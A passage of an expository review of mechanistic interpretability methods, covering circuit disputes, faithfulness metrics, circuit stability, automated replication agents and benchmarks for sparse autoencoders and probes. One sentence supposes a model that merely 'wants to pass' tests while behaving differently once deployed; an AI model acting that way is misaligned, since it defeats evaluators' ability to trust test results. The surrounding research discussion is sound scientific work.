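Randomising a whole model shows whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers shows what those layers contributed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes such random controls among its suggested guidelines for checking experiments. They often take little extra compute, since a researcher can randomise an already trained model without training another. It is hard to justify leaving them out of a study that claims to have found something a network learned.

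### Explanations as statistical estimates

Beating a random network is still a low bar. The XOR networks had been trained and had learned the task, and they had thousands of explanations anyway. *Dead Salmons* therefore proposes a larger change, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A pollster doesn't report only that a party has 40% of the vote, but also how the sample was chosen and how far off the figure might be. An interpretability researcher would similarly state three things in advance: the questions that the explanation has to answer about the network, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and the measure of error. If *q* stands for a question and *D* for the measure of error, the score of an explanation *e* is

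$$L(e) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } D(\text{the network's result on } q,\ e\text{'s prediction for } q)$$

If exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, the problem is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. If even the best has a large error, the researcher was considering the wrong kind of explanation. On this view, researchers can address the dispute over whether features are directions by measuring how much error remains when only directions are allowed.

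The choice of questions matters most when a network has backup routes. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does a circuit with only B or one with both. Preferring smaller circuits makes it harder to find the right explanation, because it rules out the complete circuit and doesn't decide between the two partial ones.

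Two more interventions distinguish the circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result correctly. More demanding interventions can therefore rule out more explanations, and adding a test can never increase the number that are exactly right. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the explanations, since the backup may operate only in some contexts.

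The proposal also lets researchers choose questions that favour the explanation they like, as long as they disclose the choice. This is less than one might hope for, but if readers know that a team compared two of the 56 algorithms that Méloux and colleagues listed for XOR in a network of that depth, they will take a perfect score less seriously. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. This seems right, provided that people don't later cite that work as a test.

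Better methods may not make all this unnecessary, because many of the fixes for old failures so far, such as limits on the power of probes and comparisons with random baselines, have been statistical ones that researchers introduced separately for each method. A pragmatist could say that only usefulness matters, which works if somebody has measured usefulness against a proper control. Without one, a benchmark result can be spurious, like the brain activity that an fMRI analysis appeared to find in a dead salmon.

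### Can several explanations be true at once?

Perhaps the search for one right explanation is a mistake. A biologist can explain a heartbeat by the flow of ions through cell membranes or by the heart's function as a pump, and the two accounts are compatible. Many philosophers of science think the world is too complicated for any single explanation, and that different ones suit different purposes. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is easier.

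At least one dispute in interpretability ended this way. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a small network. A third study found that both were partly correct and that their experiments hadn't been comparable. The contradiction came from treating each partial explanation as a complete one.

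Méloux and colleagues designed their experiment with this reply in mind. Their explanations all concern the same behaviour of the same network, at the same level of detail and by the same standard, so a difference of level can't explain why there are so many. A pluralist could still accept the result and say that the network implements both XOR algorithms, since each correctly predicted the effect of every swap it covered. But then "the network implements this algorithm" means much less than most people who write such sentences intend, because it doesn't rule out that the network also implements another.

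Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on what they predict. If two of them agree about every input and every intervention, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience, as it is in mechanics. If they agree only on the prompts tested, at most one is right about the rest, and it's worth finding an experiment that distinguishes them. Gao and colleagues did something like this when they used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes on long lists that a model that really counted brackets wouldn't have made. The same problem arises with a model that behaves well in every test. "It wants to help" and "it wants to pass" fit the test results equally well, but they conflict once the model is in use, and treating them as descriptions at different levels won't reconcile them.

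## Do findings reproduce and carry over to other models?

A second team can check a result in several ways, and a failure means something different in each. For the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John, rerunning the original code on the original prompts should give the same 87%. If it doesn't, the code has a bug or the paper left something out. Writing new code and new prompts for GPT-2 small tests the claim itself. Looking for the circuit in another model, on another task or in differently built sentences tests whether the finding generalizes. If it doesn't generalize, the original claim about GPT-2 small could still be true.

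Few findings have had all these checks. The best-documented dispute concerns networks so small that one might expect no dispute at all.

### Two accounts of the same network

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. Examples include addition modulo 113 and the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained a network with one hidden layer to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

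Their explanation generalises the dials that add numbers. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and one can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. With three cards, swapping the last two and then the first two turns 1 2 3 into 1 3 2 and then into 3 1 2. In matrices, with the earlier shuffle on the right, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

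To score a possible answer, the network multiplies this result by the matrix that undoes that answer, then adds up the diagonal from top left to bottom right. For the right answer, the two matrices cancel, leaving 1s along the diagonal and a score of 3. The other five shuffles score 1 or 0. For five cards, the network mostly used a more compact set of 4-by-4 matrices.

The evidence looked strong. In the main network, this set and a simpler one together explained 85% of the variation in the output scores. The simpler set only records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. Replacing the relevant neuron activity with the entries of the product matrix reduced the loss by 70%. The pattern recurred in seven groups and two network designs.

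Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. Apart from the simple even-or-odd case, they found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices. In their account, each neuron helps check one small fact about the result, such as whether card 1 ends up in fifth place.

Card 1 ends up fifth only if the first shuffle moves it to the place from which the second shuffle fills fifth place. Suppose the network gives the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 and subtracts the number for the place where the second shuffle gets its fifth card. If both are second place, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron is inactive. If the second shuffle fills fifth place from fourth place instead, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron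 is active and card 1 can't be fifth. A negative result would also leave the neuron inactive, so a partner neuron with every sign reversed covers those cases. Twenty-five such facts, one for each card and place, identify any shuffle. The shuffles that put a given card in a given place form a coset.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and more than 99% of the neurons followed cosets to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't lowered the accuracy of only two of the five-card networks, to 98% and 99%. To test the cancellation directly, the team reversed the sign of the numbers for one shuffle, which cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Making each neuron ignore the sign of its sum, so that it could perform its partner's function as well as its own, reduced the loss from about two millionths to less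 than a trillionth.

Both accounts looked right partly because they predict much the same output. In the three-card example, adding up the matrix's diagonal counts the cards that the true result and a proposed answer put in the same place. A network that checks the cards one at a time gets the same count without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues pointed out that the scores supporting the matrix account therefore couldn't distinguish it from its rival.

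### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed, in which the matrices move a small set of points onto one another. The points can be the corners of a tetrahedron for four cards, or five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for five cards. Neurons that track these points depend on the matrices, as Chughtai's team had seen, and respond identically to all shuffles that send a point to the same place, as Stander's team had seen.

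Both teams had described single neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, with weights arranged so that the right answer gets the highest score. This also explained why networks learned one set of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size, a question left open in 2023. The common set moves 5 points, so it needs 25 neurons, while the rarer one moves at least 10 and needs 100.

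A tidier story isn't necessarily truer, so the team tried to prove something with it. Anybody can measure this network's accuracy by running all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. If an explanation is right, it should offer a shortcut:

1. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in that network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's deviations could shrink the lead.

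If the lead is 4 and can shrink by at most 3, the real network must get that pair right, but if the lead could shrink by 5, the program can't guarantee a correct answer. The share of pairs with a guarantee is a minimum for the network's accuracy. Vague explanations do badly on this test because the program has to use the worst case for anything they leave unspecified.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five cards. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them, and the team couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as running every pair. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. When the team inspected these, they found that many worked differently from what the account describes. Some, for example, lacked neurons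 for certain pairs of points.

That failure is the best argument for the method, because all 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported. Judging by those patterns alone, one explanation would have seemed to cover every network. The interventions were also worse at telling explanations apart than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset method as described, and the results were in the same direction as Stander's.

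A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, however, because the result depends on how someone turned the informal account into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that their version of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. The test also works only for tasks with a definite right answer, and much of what a language model does has no such answer.

The dispute took 20 months to resolve, from the first paper to the third, although the task was fully defined and the networks had a single hidden layer. Training new networks and proposing a rival explanation settled it. Rerunning the original code couldn't have, because the teams disagreed about what the results meant. A similar mistake about a large language model could last much longer, because training a new copy is very expensive.

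Even a complete account of one of these networks could be wrong about another with the same design and task. *Zoom In* had proposed that similar circuits form in different networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* split this into a weak claim, that networks draw on a common family of mechanisms, and a strong claim, that they learn the same ones. It found support only for the weak claim. Fifty networks with the same design and task, trained from different random weights, learned different selections of matrices.

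### Scores that depend on the experiment

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the 87% faithfulness score of the name circuit in GPT-2 small depends heavily on how the experiment is run. The original team had overwritten the heads outside the circuit with average activations. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from another prompt instead. It was also lower when they overwrote a head at every position in the text, including those where the circuit uses it.

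Overwriting single connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This result is awkward because this version most directly tests the original claim, which was about particular connections between heads at particular positions.

A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original team averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and that the circuit matched the model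 well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

They also compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. Neuroscientists have had similar trouble. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that research groups reached different results from the same brain data, even when asking the same question.

Some findings disagree because the experiments measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that researchers build by translating a short program directly into weights, so the right circuit is known. One connection in such a network carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. If researchers ablate the connection by copying in its activation from another prompt, nothing changes and it looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero instead destroys the position information, which makes the connection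 look essential. Three automated search methods had appeared to miss part of the right circuit. When the team compared the methods' output with the circuit that suited the kind of ablation the methods used, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

A clear description of the ablation would therefore remove some apparent contradictions. It wouldn't make a weak circuit strong, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests of whether published circuits are as good as people hope:

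- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random.

They tried these on two circuits that researchers had built into networks and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

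| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the last two circuits come from GPT-2 small. The others come from toy networks, so the results are worse for the more realistic model. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the date circuit's, without noticeably reducing how well either circuit matched the model.

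But the circuits are far from arbitrary, since the name and date circuits matched GPT-2 small better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. The first test is also demanding, because a circuit can fail it by being only slightly but consistently worse than the model. However, a circuit passes the first two tests unless the data show a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

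People found those four circuits largely by hand. Many researchers now use programs that score every connection on a set of prompts, average each connection's scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. Patching each connection is slow, so the programs usually estimate the effect of patching by multiplying the change in an activation by the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examined how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

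The researchers drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole circuit search on each. They also changed the wording, the corruption and the program's settings. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the total number of distinct connections across the two. Two circuits of 100 connections with 60 in common would score 60/140, or about 43%. Almost every kind of change produced substantially different circuits, and no choice of method was consistently more stable than the rest.

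The estimates caused only part of the problem. For the name task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection, and these effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. A connection can matter for one sentence and not for another, so this variation is real rather than measurement error, and the "average" circuit depends on the mix of sentences. Using more prompts would reduce the influence of chance, but it wouldn't help where several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues recommend that everyone rerun the search on resampled prompts and report how much the circuits vary. This takes little effort compared with the work that could be wasted by building on a circuit that different prompts would have changed.

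### The same circuit elsewhere

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that circuits were more stable across models than this sensitivity would suggest. They studied four simple tasks, including the name and date tasks, throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In models of very different sizes, the heads that copy the right name appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned to do the name task.

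Individual heads gained and lost their roles during training, sometimes late, but the steps of the computation stayed the same. Those steps were also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components. A description of the steps would therefore have remained useful after a list of the heads was out of date.

Even the steps don't carry over unchanged, though, because the same kind of head can have opposite effects on the task in different models. In GPT-2 small, some heads suppress names the model is already inclined to say, which works against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that heads of this kind help in the Pythia models, because they mostly suppress the wrong name.

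There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The tasks had to be easy enough for small models, and the Pythia models share a design and training data, so we would expect them to resemble each other. Tigges and colleagues also found their circuits with one of the automated methods that Méloux and colleagues later showed to be unstable, so some of the changes they saw in a circuit's size and components may come from the search. If anything, that makes the stability of the steps more impressive.

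In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo and colleagues also reproduced the name circuit in GPT-2 medium, with better results than the original team's first look had suggested. They then examined a task in which the model reads about several coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for one task were also in the circuit for the other. Results like this could turn case studies into general knowledge, because an account of one task helped the team predict something about another.

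Changing the form of the prompt is a milder test, and circuits seem to survive it in part. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the prompts for the name task and found that the model reused the circuit with some extra connections. The 2026 paper ran a similar test on a different task, choosing attention heads with symbolic prompts and trying them on prompts in ordinary language. It treats positive effects as evidence of partial reuse, but cautions that both versions ended in yes or no, so the shared heads might handle the answer rather than weigh the evidence. The same doubt applies to the name and coloured-objects tasks, because both end with the model copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

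On this evidence, types of components and rough procedures carry over much better than exact circuits. But the evidence comes mostly from easy tasks in small models, and in the much larger Chinchilla, even a slight change of format caused problems.

### AI agents that repeat experiments

Researchers ran most of these checks as part of work on new papers. Standalone replications have fewer outlets, and Lan and colleagues complain that many end up scattered across blog posts, forum threads and chat servers. They mention one organisation, Second Look Research, that aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings. These are mainly for teaching, but newcomers can also use them to check quickly whether a result still appears when the code runs.

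AI agents could do much more of this work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of agents that check interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. Some agents compare the report with the plan and the code. Another repeats the experiment without access to the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. Others test whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

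The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects and asked human experts to fill in the same checklists. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the experts missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements, and a version that couldn't run code did far worse. In one project, MechEvalAgent repeated an experiment and got a score of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The original score was based on only some of the examples.

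More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often a mundane one such as a missing package. AI agents produced 20 of the projects and people only 10, so this is not a failure rate for the field.

The comparison with people is also limited because the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project. A second expert might have caught some of the 51 extra failures, and there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed. Bai and colleagues also ran each automated check three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which made both real detections and false alarms more likely. However, the experts rated the agents' judgements above 4.7 out of 5, so most of the reported problems were probably real.

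Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Mechanist*, building a system that proposes explanations, runs the experiments and checks the results. They tested how reliably it ran experiments by having it reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and another AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged the outcomes, and Mechanist did better than both Claude Code and an earlier "AI scientist" system. This tested the system more than the papers, because a failure to reproduce a result may be the agent's fault. If it succeeds with a well-known paper, the conclusion may have come from its training data, a risk that Bai and colleagues also raise.

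Mechanist also produces new findings that need checking. In Pythia-1B, for example, it identified an attention head that helps the model report what somebody else believes. Switching the head off cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%, but left accuracy on questions about the facts at 71%. One of Mechanist's agents tests whether supported conclusions hold under a different method, dataset or model, which is more than many human researchers do, but the system is still checking its own work. Unless independent checking also speeds up, automated research will produce case studies faster than anyone can test whether they hold.

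### What outsiders can rerun

Lan and colleagues describe interpretability as a field that doesn't rely heavily on closed academic or industrial structures. The disputes over the card-shuffling networks and the name circuit support this description. Anyone can train the card-shuffling networks on modest hardware or download GPT-2 small, where the name circuit was found, so critics could test the claims without permission.

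Researchers sometimes need more than a model's final weights. To study how circuits form, Tigges and colleagues needed copies of a model saved throughout its training. Pythia includes 154 such copies for each model. The team had to leave out OLMo, another open model family, because some of its copies were missing at the time.

Outsiders can check much less of the work on commercial models. Without the weights, they can't rerun the Haiku experiments or test another steering vector on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can apply the same methods to open models, as Shone and Dunlap did with the Jacobian lens. Success there supports the method but can't confirm that Haiku plans its rhymes. If an open model didn't plan, Anthropic could reasonably reply that Haiku is a different model.

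## Are the methods measurably getting better?

Interpretability researchers can't test a new method on a language model the way a chemist tests a new instrument on a sample with known contents, because nobody has a complete account of how a large model does anything. If two methods find different circuits for the same behaviour, researchers have no known correct circuit to check them against.

Researchers have three ways around this problem. They can agree on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scores that substitute for the missing answers. They can compare a method with a simpler one on a practical task, where they can tell which does better without having those answers. Or they can build a network with a known mechanism and check whether a method finds it.

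### A shared test for circuits

Teams that proposed a new way of finding circuits usually tested it on one or two tasks, often with their own measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to make such results comparable. All entrants get the same tasks and the same pairs of prompts for patching, and their final scores come from test questions they can't see. The tasks include choosing between two names, arithmetic and school science questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

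To enter the circuit half of the benchmark, a team ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark's software then builds circuits of different sizes from the top of the ranking, starting with 0.1% of the connections, and calculates the faithfulness of each:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here *m* is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one, and the empty circuit is the model with every part patched over. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

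Faithfulness used to serve two purposes that don't always agree, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two measures. With *k* as the fraction of connections in the circuit, these are

$$\text{performance ratio} = \int_0^1 f\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1-f|\,dk$$

The ratio measures how well a method finds the parts that help the model get the right answer, and higher is better. The distance measures how well it explains everything the model does, including its mistakes, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 until they include 20% of the connections, and 1 from then on. The distance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the ratio is 0.9. If the circuits below 20% scored 1.5 instead, the distance would still be 0.1, but the ratio would rise to 1.1.

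A random ranking gets a distance of about 0.7. The best methods got between 0.01 and 0.03 on the name task, and 0.18 on the hardest science questions. The benchmark also recorded a real but uneven improvement from one method to the next. Attribution patching, the quick estimate that most automated searches use, relies on the output's sensitivity at a single point. A refined version averages the sensitivity at several points between the two prompts. On the name task in Qwen 2.5, a small open model, this cut the distance from 0.15 to 0.02. It made no difference in GPT-2 small and was slightly worse on the hardest science questions. Researchers lacked this kind of evidence when every team had its own measure.

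### Finding an intermediate value

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 25. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying, so if a researcher copies the carried value from that sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

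No method did well on carrying. In Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance, and in Llama the best method averaged 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carried value, or may store it in a non-linear form that the methods can't detect. A low score could therefore mean that the method is bad or that the researchers were wrong about the model.

The scores were better when the task was to change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving other facts alone. One entry in a later open competition on the benchmark improved on these scores considerably (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The table gives the average percentage of successful swaps across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

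| What the researcher swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected latents of a sparse autoencoder | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected dimensions of the original vector | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Competition entry with a non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

Distributed alignment search builds its directions from labelled examples of the target value, so it should do better than methods that start with ready-made parts. The comparison between latents and the vector's original dimensions is fairer, because Mueller and colleagues used the same examples to select from both. The latents did slightly worse, which is a poor result for a method that people adopted because the original dimensions seemed too tangled to use.

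The winning entry's gain of 12 points on countries is not clear evidence of rapid progress, because the entry could have scored higher either by finding the model's own representation of countries or by learning part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough function can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, and Arad and colleagues warn that the new scores need further checks for this reason.

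There were gains in the circuit half as well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, an entry that combined four methods raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for the refined version of attribution patching. Another entry dropped connections that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, which is a sensible response to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. No entry was best everywhere. A ratio of 2.43 also counts as a success on this measure even though it means that the circuits moved the answer more than twice as far as the whole model does, which is odd for a description of that model.

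Only four teams took part, and many of them left out the larger models. With so few participants, the benchmark can't do much to unite the field.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who design sparse autoencoders have always been able to measure progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. But an autoencoder could do this perfectly without explaining anything. If its dictionary had a separate latent for every possible activation, it could reconstruct each one without error using a single latent.

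In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with better reconstruction also do better on other things people want from them. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. These include how much of the model's performance remains when it runs on reconstructed activations, how well a language model can predict from a latent's label when it will be active, how often absorption occurs, and whether researchers can change the country a model gives for a city without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

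Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better scores on the other measures. The clearest case is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs, but it did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Larger dictionaries also improved reconstruction and made latents easier to label, but in most designs they made absorption worse. Years of work on reconstruction may therefore have made some latents less useful.

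This was a good reason to replace one score with eight, provided the eight are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests, including a newer version of one. Chanin, who had helped build the benchmark, concluded that people should stop using two of its measures.

For one of these measures, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so it confuses profession with gender. They then switch off the few latents most closely associated with gender and see whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The other measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether switching off the latents for one profession damages the classifier for that profession and leaves the others intact.

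In the simplest check, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times, changing only the test's random seed. With 50 latents switched off, the standard deviation of the second measure was 23% of its average. Chanin also scored autoencoders throughout training. With 500 latents switched off, both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

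The other measures passed these checks but often failed to detect the small differences that designers usually need to compare. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. The variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, each seed produced a different winner, so anyone who trained each variant only once would have picked a winner by chance.

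This also weakens the case for the Matryoshka design a little, since two of the five measures on which it did best are the ones Chanin rejects. Its advantage on absorption doesn't depend on those two. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a handful of latents. This version uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, so collecting more data may be part of the remedy.

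*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which only one half is trained and the other keeps its random starting weights. When classifiers could use five latents, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% lower. If a dictionary of mostly random directions can do nearly as well, a good score is weak evidence that the directions belong to the model.

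### Competing with a prompt

Benchmarks of this kind compare autoencoders with one another, so the best one could still be worse than a much simpler method. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods already beat autoencoders on several of their tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly compares autoencoders with simpler methods for two proposed uses, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it.

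The 500 concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents, so an autoencoder had supposedly found each one. Each concept had 144 short training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses in the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the rest. The detection test included some deliberately difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense. A detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

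For steering, a language model marked each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \tfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \tfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three brings the whole score down to zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore gets nothing. These are the averages for two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

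| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to write about something worked more than five times as well as steering it with a latent. The difference between average activations also beat the latents on both tasks, and it takes very little computation. It is the same kind of steering vector as in the Sonnet tests, but calculated from many examples instead of one pair.

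The labels seem to have caused much of the problem with detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and chose the latent that best fitted the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the published labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. But counting words scored almost as well as 0.917, partly because text written by a language model has statistical patterns that give it away, so the test was easier than it looks. Choosing latents by their fit to the training examples also did not improve steering.

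Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up the point about labels by replacing the automatic ones with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A latent that was active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma 2 with them. On several of the websites, the latents now did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting.

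This correction is fair because it shows that some latents control what their labels describe. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with the best matches, so it doesn't show that an autoencoder will have a good latent for any concept someone needs. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for everyday use and call it "controlled damage" to the model. They value it more as a check on labels, because a latent is more convincingly a baseball latent if it makes a model write about baseball than if it only activates on a collection of posts.

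They also argue that prompting is an unfair comparison because companies train these models to follow prompts. That is true, but somebody who wants a model to write about baseball has no reason to care. It would matter for a task where prompts don't work, such as controlling a model that resists.

### Linear probes

Detecting concepts in activations looked more promising, especially when the training data are poor. Suppose a company has only a few examples of harmful requests, and most of them happen to be long. A probe that uses the whole activation vector might learn to detect length instead of harmful intent. If an autoencoder had a latent for harmful intent, a probe restricted to a few latents should be less likely to make this mistake.

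*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea under conditions that should have favoured the latents: small training sets, mislabelled training data, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on latents did not consistently beat ordinary probes on the original activations. The latents also seemed useful for spotting accidental patterns and bad data, but the team then found simple methods that got similar results.

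*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the team's new results as "substantially more negative" than those it had published earlier, and suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The researchers' opinion of the method fell as their baselines improved. This is common in machine learning, and it is a reason to distrust any success that nobody has yet tried to match with a simpler method.

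In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on some kinds of data and tested them on others, because a detector that works only on familiar attacks isn't much use. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. As a result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

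When a linear probe outperforms a method that first splits activations into latents, the result counts against the idea that this split makes activations more useful. It doesn't count against studying model internals in general, because a linear probe also reads a model's activations.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

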